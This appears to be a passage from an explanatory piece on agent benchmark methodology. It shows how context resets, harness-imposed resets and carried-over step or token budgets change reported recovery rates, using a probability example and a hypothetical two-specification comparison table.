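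The budget needs to track each resource separately, because when the agent built by Ma and colleagues clears its context, its token allowance restarts but its turn count carries over, up to a maximum of 512. It also matters what triggers a reset. In their main BrowseComp result, the agent scored 72.83, but on that benchmark the harness also discarded the whole context whenever it filled up. The score therefore covers both resets that the model initiated and any that the harness imposed.

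If the budget restarts with every reset, a recovery rate may mostly reflect the number of resets. Suppose each session succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Then at least one of ten sessions succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89, even though no session is more likely to succeed than the first.

In a hypothetical example of the rule, an agent gets stuck at step 30 and repeats a failed edit until step 60, when its harness clears the context. The files and notes stay as they are, and the new session passes all the tests at step 85.

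| | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | Model with its harness | Model in one context |
| Permitted operations | Context resets | None, and a reset ends the run |
| Trigger | Harness, after 30 identical failures | Not applicable |
| What persists | Files and notes | Not applicable after a reset |
| Budget | 100 steps in total, carried over | 100 steps in total |
| Result | Recovered, finished at step 85 | Failed at step 60 |

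Specification A suits someone who wants to leave the whole system running unattended, while specification B suits someone who wants to know whether the model can get out of a dead end on its own. The step budget alone can also reverse the result. If specification A allowed 80 steps in total, the run would fail five steps before finishing. If it allowed 80 steps per session, the run would count as recovered with 55 steps left.
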